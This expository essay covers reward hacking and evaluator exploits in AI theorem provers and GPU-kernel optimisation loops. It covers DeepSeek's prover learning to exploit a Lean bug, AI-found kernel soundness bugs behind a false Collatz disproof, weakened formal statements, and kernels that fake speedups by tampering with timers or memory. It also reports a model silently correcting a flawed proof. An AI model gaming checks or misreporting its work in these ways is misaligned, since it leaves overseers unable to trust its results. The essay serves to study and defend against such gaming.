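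Thomas Zhu, who traced much of the fault, first thought that the model had found it by coincidence. He changed his mind the next day because `Cardinal.toNat` had appeared "completely out of the blue". Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous model, which ran in the same test environment. Training is therefore the most likely explanation. Once a model has used the trick by luck and been rewarded, reinforcement learning makes it use the trick more often. This doesn't require a plan, and there is no written reasoning to check for one, because the extra solutions came from the mode in which the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

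### What an audit of the axioms removes

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter model with Lean 4.15.0, and some of its `apply?` proofs still passed. According to the Zulip discussion, the silent failure had affected only versions up to 4.12.0. The newer version stores the theorem and records that it depends on `sorry`, but the standard scoring procedure only checked that a proof compiled and scanned it for `sorry`.

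Vamshi and Yang compared independent samples of complete proofs from the model with a tree search. In the search, the model suggests intermediate steps in words and rates them, and a branch gains value when Lean accepts proofs written for it. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on `sorry`. The table gives the results for the 659 problems then in PutnamBench.

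| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted before the audit | Left after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Increasing the number of independent proofs from 32 to 128 added five acceptances but only one real solution. This is the expected result of a long search when good candidates are rare and the proposer can trigger a flaw in the evaluator.

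The audit also reversed the ranking of two models. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve 44 problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, another open prover, appeared to solve 36. The audit cut DeepSeek's total to 25 and left Goedel's unchanged.

Each Putnam figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the extra false proofs to the tree search. The search could plausibly have contributed, though, because it spends more time on branches where Lean has accepted something. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from Goedel or Kimina, and none from DeepSeek's model on MiniF2F or two physics benchmarks. They cite DeepSeek's report as linking the pattern to the Lean bug, so the company seems to have revised its account of the "skill".

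The case for auditing every accepted proof is strong, since the audit takes one extra command and removed up to 44% of a model's apparent solutions. But the command can have bugs. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu accidentally found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem whose proof relied on `sorry`. Lean did print an error in that case, so an audit script needs to check both errors and axioms.

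### Bugs found on request

DeepSeek's model earned its false rewards without any bug in the kernel. Kernel bugs are harder to find, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

One soundness bug in the official kernel, meaning a bug that allows a proof of a false statement, came to light in July. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering it. The kernel checked definitions and theorems for leftover placeholders but skipped "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. An attacker could use the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to interfere. The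 bug did not affect comparator.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator alone could not stop the next false proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and without `sorry`. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker he had helped to write. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`.

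De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handled nested types. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean calls this definition nested because it mentions lists of the thing it defines, and the kernel translates it into a simpler form. The translation left out any part of the definition that played no role in building members. The kernel should have checked that part before dropping it, but it checked only the translation and so missed any badly formed expression there.

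The disproof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. If the same definition had been written as ordinary Lean source, the elaborator would have rejected it with an error. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can also bypass the elaborator by editing compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

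The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the separate kernel written in Rust. That version checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it didn't check a type name in expressions that extract one part of a structure. The disproof exploited the bugs in both kernels. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

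De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two different bugs. That is right, but the protection is weaker against an attacker. Two kernels with unrelated bugs will rarely both make a mistake on the same honest proof, whereas someone who knows about both bugs can write one proof that triggers both. The protection then depends on how hard it is to find a bug in each kernel and how quickly users install the fixes.

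Nobody knows for sure why the two bugs were found so close together. Kumar believes it was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find both had become available at that time.

Another checker, lean4lean, would not have helped even if it had been up to date, because it had copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions, including the bug. Mario Carneiro is writing lean4lean in Lean together with a proof that it follows Lean's rules, but that proof did not yet cover these definitions.

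### The repairs

Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. According to Lean's notes (2026) on the repaired version, 4.32.2, the bug could be exploited even against comparator, and anyone who checks untrusted proofs should update nanoda too. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers check for new versions every day.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI that specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 describe three of the six bugs as affecting soundness and a fourth as possibly doing so. One of them could also get past comparator if the user had not added an external checker. Nanoda caught all six. Nobody had designed the bugs to fool Nanoda, so this is good evidence that its errors are largely independent of those in Lean's kernel.

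A security notice on Openwall (2026) warns that the danger extends beyond mathematics. Companies can use Lean to verify software, and a malicious add-on could make a false guarantee look checked. The notice quotes de Moura as expecting more of this, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

More cases followed, including some outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem next to the blue marks that Lean's editor uses for checked proofs. The security company's researchers found the fault while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. As in the DeepSeek case, the proof looked fine on screen, but the kernel was not at fault.

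### Kernels with a proof behind them

Fixing bugs one at a time can't show that none are left. Breitner describes looking for a stronger guarantee.

His first idea was a checker that would justify each step it took. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that every Lean expression stood for a set. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it had to prove that the old and new versions stood for the same set. Whenever it assigned a type to an expression, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof without anyone having to prove the checker itself correct.

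After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because the sets required a lot of bookkeeping and the checker had to repeat checks that an ordinary kernel can skip. Breitner kept one by-product, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated type definitions from a handful of simple ones and proves that the rebuilt definitions behave like the originals.

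Breitner eventually produced a checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. Since `False` can't be true in any model, con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

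The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model must be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel must have checked the consistency proof correctly. This sounds circular, since that kernel had the bugs. But a wrong proof would have had to exploit one of them, and anyone can run the same proof through nanoda.
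- Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program, must do so faithfully. This includes the library that handles very large numbers.

Breitner addressed the third assumption with a second kernel, con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug, so a compiler error is unlikely to explain why a proof passes both. The guarantee for con-ron depends on Aeneas representing Rust correctly.

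The proof doesn't make con-leche slow. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it can check the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Since October 2026 Lean has come with four extra kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command runs all of them on a project, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. De Moura expects Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean within months, which would make three verified kernels. A public test site for Lean checkers now lists 36 of them.

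De Moura writes that the current method of exporting a proof to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. However, Anthropic had its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem checked with comparator and nanoda.

In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Breitner, members of the Lean community rushed to check the proof and turned to con-leche. A kernel exploit was an obvious suspicion, because an AI had settled a famous problem less than four months after the Collatz episode. Con-leche's theorem addresses that suspicion more directly than another unverified kernel could, because an accepted proof can't depend on a programming mistake in con-leche's checking code.

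### Would anyone notice an attack that nobody asked for?

Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without explicit instructions. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He considers the worry theoretical so far, though he thinks the bugs themselves warranted verified checkers.

A Lean user who writes as GasStationManager (2025) had made the opposite case in *A more robust RL pipeline*, soon after the DeepSeek discovery. They argued that training a prover on Lean's verdicts rewards it for breaking the checker, and that the people in charge would get no warning when it did. The DeepSeek case supports the second claim particularly well. The company's researchers saw the strange proofs, took them for a new skill and printed two as examples. Outsiders recognised the mistake within days, but only because the proofs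 were public.

GasStationManager proposed adding canaries, statements known to be false, to the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, the engineers know that the checker has a flaw. They could also include a statement and its negation, since a sound checker can't accept proofs of both. But if engineers discard every model that a canary exposes, they may end up with models that cheat but avoid canaries. Jason Rute, who had summarised the DeepSeek case, added that a language model may not try to prove an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to be plausible.

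Rute was more optimistic about the checker itself. He thought experts could keep the trusted code small and inspect it heavily. Training could use a fast version of the checker, while a stricter one rechecked occasional samples and all final results. GasStationManager agreed that this might be enough for proofs that need only the kernel and the standard axioms. But people who want guarantees about running programs also have to trust the compiler, which is much larger.

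Another suggestion was to have a language model read the proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's bad MiniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both spotted the gap at `apply?`. But both rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Such reviews are useful for choosing which proofs a person should examine, but too unreliable to decide whether a proof is correct.

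Breitner's remark is consistent with the DeepSeek case, because he was writing about agents that decide to look for a bug to avoid the work of a proof. The DeepSeek model wrote each proof in one go, with no opportunity to investigate Lean, and the fault it used was in the front end. Gaming an evaluator doesn't require intent, so the DeepSeek case still counts as gaming. It shows that reward alone can teach a model to exploit a Lean bug, at least one that it can trigger with a few words. It is less clear whether training could lead a model to a kernel bug. The kernel bugs found in 2026 required unusual programs, which a model is much less likely to write by chance, but current models can find such bugs when asked.

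### A bet about the coming year

In the second half of 2026, after the Collatz disproof, two people publicly bet $256 on a related question. One has researched and used formal verification for about eight years and also works in security. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

The first bettor wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and attracts discussion among Lean users, for instance because it claims an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and at least 48 hours must pass before anyone discovers that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

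The security specialist expects this to happen because a lot of money is going into training models on Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that attackers have repeatedly exploited things defenders had not considered, including physical effects inside memory chips. He thinks some cheating may already have occurred, since outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found all its kernel bugs by looking for them or found some when a model cheated in training. De Moura says an AI specialised in cybersecurity helped to search the kernel, which suggests that OpenAI was looking for bugs deliberately.

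The Lean programmer also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. Experts can load the plain data that comparator exports into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it in many ways. An exploit that gets past a kernel tends to look strange under another kind of inspection. For example, writing the bad definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary source code produces an error. Code that interferes with Lean also has to use a limited set of recognisable commands. He worries most that a small exploit could go unnoticed in millions of lines that nobody reads.

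How to count the Collatz disproof depends on the exact terms. Gopinathan diagnosed it three days after publication, which is more than 48 hours. But reviewers who examined it, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat, so it is weak evidence that a false proof can survive expert attention.

The verified kernels were released after the bet was made, and they improve the sceptic's chances on one of the two routes, exploiting a kernel bug. A proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel may pass comparator, but it now also has to get past con-leche if anyone runs it. None of the kernels can detect a mistake in the statement being proved.

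## Does an accepted proof establish the theorem people meant?

An accepted proof establishes the theorem people meant only if the formal statement expresses that theorem. Lean's kernel has no access to the paper that a Lean file accompanies, so it can't detect when the two state different theorems. A formal statement that doesn't express what its author intended is called a misformalisation.

### Statements that are too strong or too weak

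Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a simple example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```lean
∀ (n a b c : ℕ), 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author forgot to require that a, b and c be greater than 0.

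That mistake made the statement too strong to be true, so nobody will announce a proof of it. A system that also looks for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, would find the counterexample almost immediately. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the prover then succeeds and the result looks like a breakthrough.

Karazoupis made such a mistake on purpose. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, started from the even Goldbach conjecture, which for even numbers n from 6 upwards means that n = p + q for some odd primes p and q. He replaced the equation with

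(p + q) − n = 0.

The two conditions are equivalent for ordinary integers. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the new condition holds whenever p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 add up to 6, so this one pair satisfies the new condition for every n in the conjecture. When n is 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0.

The public comparator website reported that all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested the pair with ordinary integer arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, starting at 6. The pair failed for all of them except 6.

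As he points out, this doesn't refute Goldbach's conjecture or show that the kernels are unsound. It also doesn't show how often people make such mistakes by accident. An experienced Lean user would probably notice the subtraction in a one-line statement but might well miss it inside a definition in another file.

Other Lean conventions can hide an error in the same way. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a textbook defines k as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. The definition is meaningless because no such n exists: x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But a natural translation into Lean sets k to 0, and Lean will then accept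 theorems about k.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always tell whether a definition of this kind makes sense. With more complicated equations, the question becomes a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve. But this result is about the worst case, and it limits human translators just as much. A careful translator can treat the existence of k as a separate claim that needs proof. If nobody can find that proof, the translation remains unfinished, which is much better than a wrong one.

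### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. Only some came with Lean code, so the release is a natural test of what the code adds. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

The company soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because about 55% of the papers had no code. Even if three errors fell on papers at random, all three papers would lack code about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). If the papers shared a single error, the chance would be closer to one in two.

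Buzzard writes on Xena that 290 theorems came with Lean code, but that in around 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. Paper 194, for example, is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. He considers that result impressive in itself. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

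In these cases, the Lean statements may be exactly what the code's author intended, so they aren't really misformalisations. But a reader who sees a conjecture in the title and a link to Lean code could easily conclude that Lean has checked the conjecture.

The published counts don't quite agree, most likely because people counted different things. Buzzard says about 45% of the papers had Lean code, which would be some 325 papers, though he counts only 290 theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. OpenAI sorts its papers into families, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's selection from the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), gives each formalised family one Lean badge. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture has one badge but at least four papers. A paper without Lean code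 can therefore seem to have it because another paper in its family does.

Buzzard has no particular reason to expect further problems in the release. But he notes that for many of the papers, nobody has yet systematically checked that the Lean statement matches the written one.

### How much must a person read?

Formal proof is most useful when a theorem is short and its proof is long. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Experts found problems, and his corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a Lean proof confirmed the theorem in November 2026. Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem requires reading only about one line.

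The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is also short enough for a person to check in a minute, even though Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Other theorems need much more background just to state. The Hodge conjecture, a problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. One proposed Lean version of the statement relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. An error in any relevant definition could change what the Lean statement means.

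In November 2026, Axiom Math, the company behind Axiom Prover, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that fit none of the list's infinite families, most of which are still missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Quanta Magazine had reported a day earlier that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work, so they may have been relying on something other than a line-by-line review.

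Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But a proof wouldn't expose a definition so loose that it also covered groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

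In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) name specification as one of three fatal weaknesses in OpenAI's approach. They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and they worry that too many machine-written proofs will exhaust the human attention this takes. For theorems like Fermat's, Lean largely resolves the worry about correctness, because a person needs to read only the statement, but it helps less when the definitions alone run to thousands of lines. It also doesn't provide the understanding that DeMillo and Lipton consider the point of a proof.

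### Erdős problem 124

Sometimes the mistake is in the written problem. Problem 124 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's questions starts with several whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the bases, they must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

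In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of this problem to Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, which returned a Lean proof within hours. Terence Tao soon explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. In the harder version, the bases have no common factor and the sums can't use 1, the zeroth power of every base.

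The easy version has a short proof. Take any power y of one of the bases. For each base d, let D be the first power of d that is at least y. The powers of d below y, including 1, add up to

(D − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (y − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least y − 1, so each power is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of the required kind. Without the 1s, the total may fall short by as much as the number of bases, and this argument fails.

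Aristotle's proof was valid, and the formal statement followed a wording that Erdős had published. Comparing the Lean code with that wording would not have revealed that mathematicians had meant a harder question. Someone had to know the literature to recognise this.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

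The loophole is presumably the external force in OpenAI's example, since Hales describes the result as blow-up with forcing. Under the official problem, a disproof of smoothness may use a smooth external force, but a proof only has to cover fluids without one. As with problem 124, experts can agree on what the written problem allows and still feel that it isn't quite the question they cared about.

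Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection in October. They accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct. Their complaint is that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one, so it can't vouch for the written argument. They give two examples:

- Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5.
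- A bound on the effect of pressure, equation 10.19 in the paper, has a different formula in Lean. The Lean proof also derives it by a substantially different method.

Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version that compiles. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct form is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was sound.

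The Navier–Stokes mismatches don't threaten the main theorem, because a weaker bound in the Lean code was evidently still enough to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its repository formalises the "results" in its papers, which is less than translating the arguments line by line. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up occurs can therefore rely on the formal proof. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can't cite the Lean code for it, and the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

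### Ways to catch a wrong statement

The most useful precaution is to have someone other than the prover write the statement before the search starts, as comparator requires. The prover then can't change the problem, but the person who wrote the statement may still have made a mistake.

Short statements make such mistakes easier to find. Problems in the lean-eval benchmark should need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional set-up, and reviewers examine each problem before it goes into a release. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors, according to Hales. Experts review its contents, and people keep using the definitions in new proofs, which tends to expose errors. Authors can also help by listing exactly what readers need to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which covers ten results OpenAI published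 in August 2026, notes that a reader could compare twelve listed statements instead of studying 249 pages.

Test lemmas are small theorems that should follow if a definition is right. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so it should be possible to prove that from a Lean definition of the group. Passing this test doesn't prove the definition right, because different finite simple groups can have the same size (there are two with 20,160 elements). One test would have exposed the error in the altered Goldbach statement, because the pair 3 and 3 passes when n is 20 and should fail.

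Trying to disprove a statement catches mistakes like the missing condition in Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the Goldbach mistake, because the weakened statement is true. A better test there is to look for a suspiciously easy proof. Provers can also try to derive a contradiction from the theorem's assumptions, or to prove the theorem without one of its important assumptions. If either attempt succeeds, something is probably wrong with the statement. Surprise alone is a less useful signal now that AI systems solve famous problems, but a proof of Goldbach that uses no prime except 3 would still reveal a mistake in the statement.

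Two people can also formalise the same problem independently and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one of them had made the Goldbach mistake, proving equivalence would be as hard as proving the conjecture, and failing to prove it would lead them to look more closely. This check wouldn't have helped with problem 124 if both had worked from the same incomplete wording.

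Language models have a mixed record as reviewers. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AIs did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalised statement in it without a fatal mistake.

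Models have improved since then. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each of the two disputed Navier–Stokes passages, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and finding a mismatch in one lemma is much easier than establishing that a whole library has none. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows written statements next to their Lean versions, with a warning that people still need to verify the match. Lean Pool, a library of nearly 15 million lines, relies on automatic checks and language models instead of the human review Mathlib uses. That lets it grow quickly, but makes its definitions a less secure basis for stating new theorems.

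### Would a prover choose an easy statement to earn its reward?

The risk is greatest when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a loop that tests only whether Lean accepts the code cannot favour a faithful translation over an unfaithful one. If the unfaithful version is easier to prove, the loop will favour it.

Suppose a system accidentally weakens the problem in 1% of its attempts. It finds a proof 90% of the time when it weakens the problem, but only 0.1% of the time when it states the problem correctly. Out of 100,000 attempts, Lean will accept about 900 proofs of weakened statements and 99 proofs of the real one. About 90% of the accepted proofs are then for the wrong theorem, even though the system rarely weakens the problem. This happens through selection alone, because the weakened statements are easier to prove. If the system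 also trains on its accepted proofs, it will probably weaken statements more often.

No public experiment seems to show a prover learning to earn a reward by making a statement easier. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the incentive exists but did not train a model. Karazoupis chose his weak statement himself. Meta's project comes closest, because AI agents wrote both the statements and the proofs, but ordinary translation errors could explain its failures. In AlphaProof's training, a separate language model translated the problems, so the prover couldn't earn a reward this way.

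The DeepSeek case makes it plausible that a system would learn to weaken the statements it proves, since that model learned from reward alone to use a fault in Lean that it had probably first triggered by luck. Weakening a statement is easier than finding a fault in Lean, and the checker would not prevent it. To test this directly, researchers could train a system on proofs of statements it had written itself, then have mathematicians judge how faithful the statements were without knowing which stage of training each came from. If the share of weakened statements rose during training, and rose less in a comparison run where the reward also depended on faithfulness, that would be good evidence that the reward was the cause.

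## What happens when similar loops are scored by tests, timings or benchmarks?

Much, though usually not all, of the progress reported for such loops disappears when someone checks it more carefully. Their evaluators try a limited number of inputs, time a program or compute a benchmark score, so their results only estimate what the designers want to know.

### Faster code for graphics chips

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. AI companies want fast GPU kernels because these programs account for most of their models' running time. A typical evaluator runs a candidate kernel and a reference version written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. It checks that the two outputs agree within a tolerance and compares the running times. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems of this kind.

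In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to evolve GPU kernels, and said that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Within days, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

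Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists among the common exploits a memory exploit in which the candidate does nothing. If the evaluator has just computed the right answer and then reads the candidate's output from the same region of memory, it compares the right answer with itself, so the candidate passes the correctness check with a very short running time.

Sakana's researchers returned to the problem in Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their new system's average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, where some kernels had fake speedups of 50x to 120x. The excluded tasks may also have been easier to speed up legitimately, so cheating may not explain the whole drop. The researchers then built a stricter benchmark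 that tries several input sizes and starting states and measures time in more than one way. On that benchmark, their evolved kernels were still up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

Newer models found ways around this sort of repair. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. When the input had exactly the test's dimensions, the kernel simply returned it, and the evaluator measured a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions the kernel computed ReLU properly, so trying more input sizes would not have exposed it.

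They made two repairs. They tested each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also switched on a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern chips, because a kernel could look fast just by using that setting when the reference version didn't. The average speedup for GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

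The slow reference version alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the narrow test inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. The models can still write fast kernels. In a lower-precision format where PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup on problems that combine several operations.

After both repairs, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code of all 453, and both flagged the same six. The researchers judged two to be legitimate and four to be hacks. When they asked for new kernels without showing the test inputs to the model writing them, none of the four hacks remained exploitable. Four is a minimum, because the count leaves out any hack that either reviewing model missed.

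Those models had five independent attempts per problem and no feedback. Agents that keep revising their code do worse in this respect. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared scores on tests the agents could use with scores on tests they couldn't. The first score improved and the second didn't in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The rate of such cases rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. These figures include innocent overfitting as well as exploits, so they don't show how often an agent cheated. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some set-ups. It had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and it made some settings worse.

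### Defending a stopwatch

An evaluator that times candidates can be gamed in more ways than one that counts edges. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 235 GPU problems, describes agents that moved work to a part of the chip the timer wasn't recording. Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy in the timed runs. Some replaced the timing function.

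The benchmark has a defence for each of these. It clears the cache and changes memory addresses before every timed run, checks that nobody has altered the timing functions, and has a language model read the code first. But these defences are based on exploits people had already seen. New exploits still turn up occasionally, so a person reviews any solution that might become the new standard for comparison.

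One of its checks works without knowing the trick. Every computation needs some number of arithmetic operations and has to move some amount of data, so its running time can't be less than

max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

A kernel that has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 on a chip that moves 8,000 gigabytes a second needs at least a millisecond. The benchmark flags anything faster for inspection. It should flag the fake ReLU, because that kernel moves no data. But as with AlphaEvolve's impossible triangle score, this check catches an exploit only when the result beats the limit. It can also flag a legitimate kernel, because the limit ignores regularities in the data that such a kernel could use.

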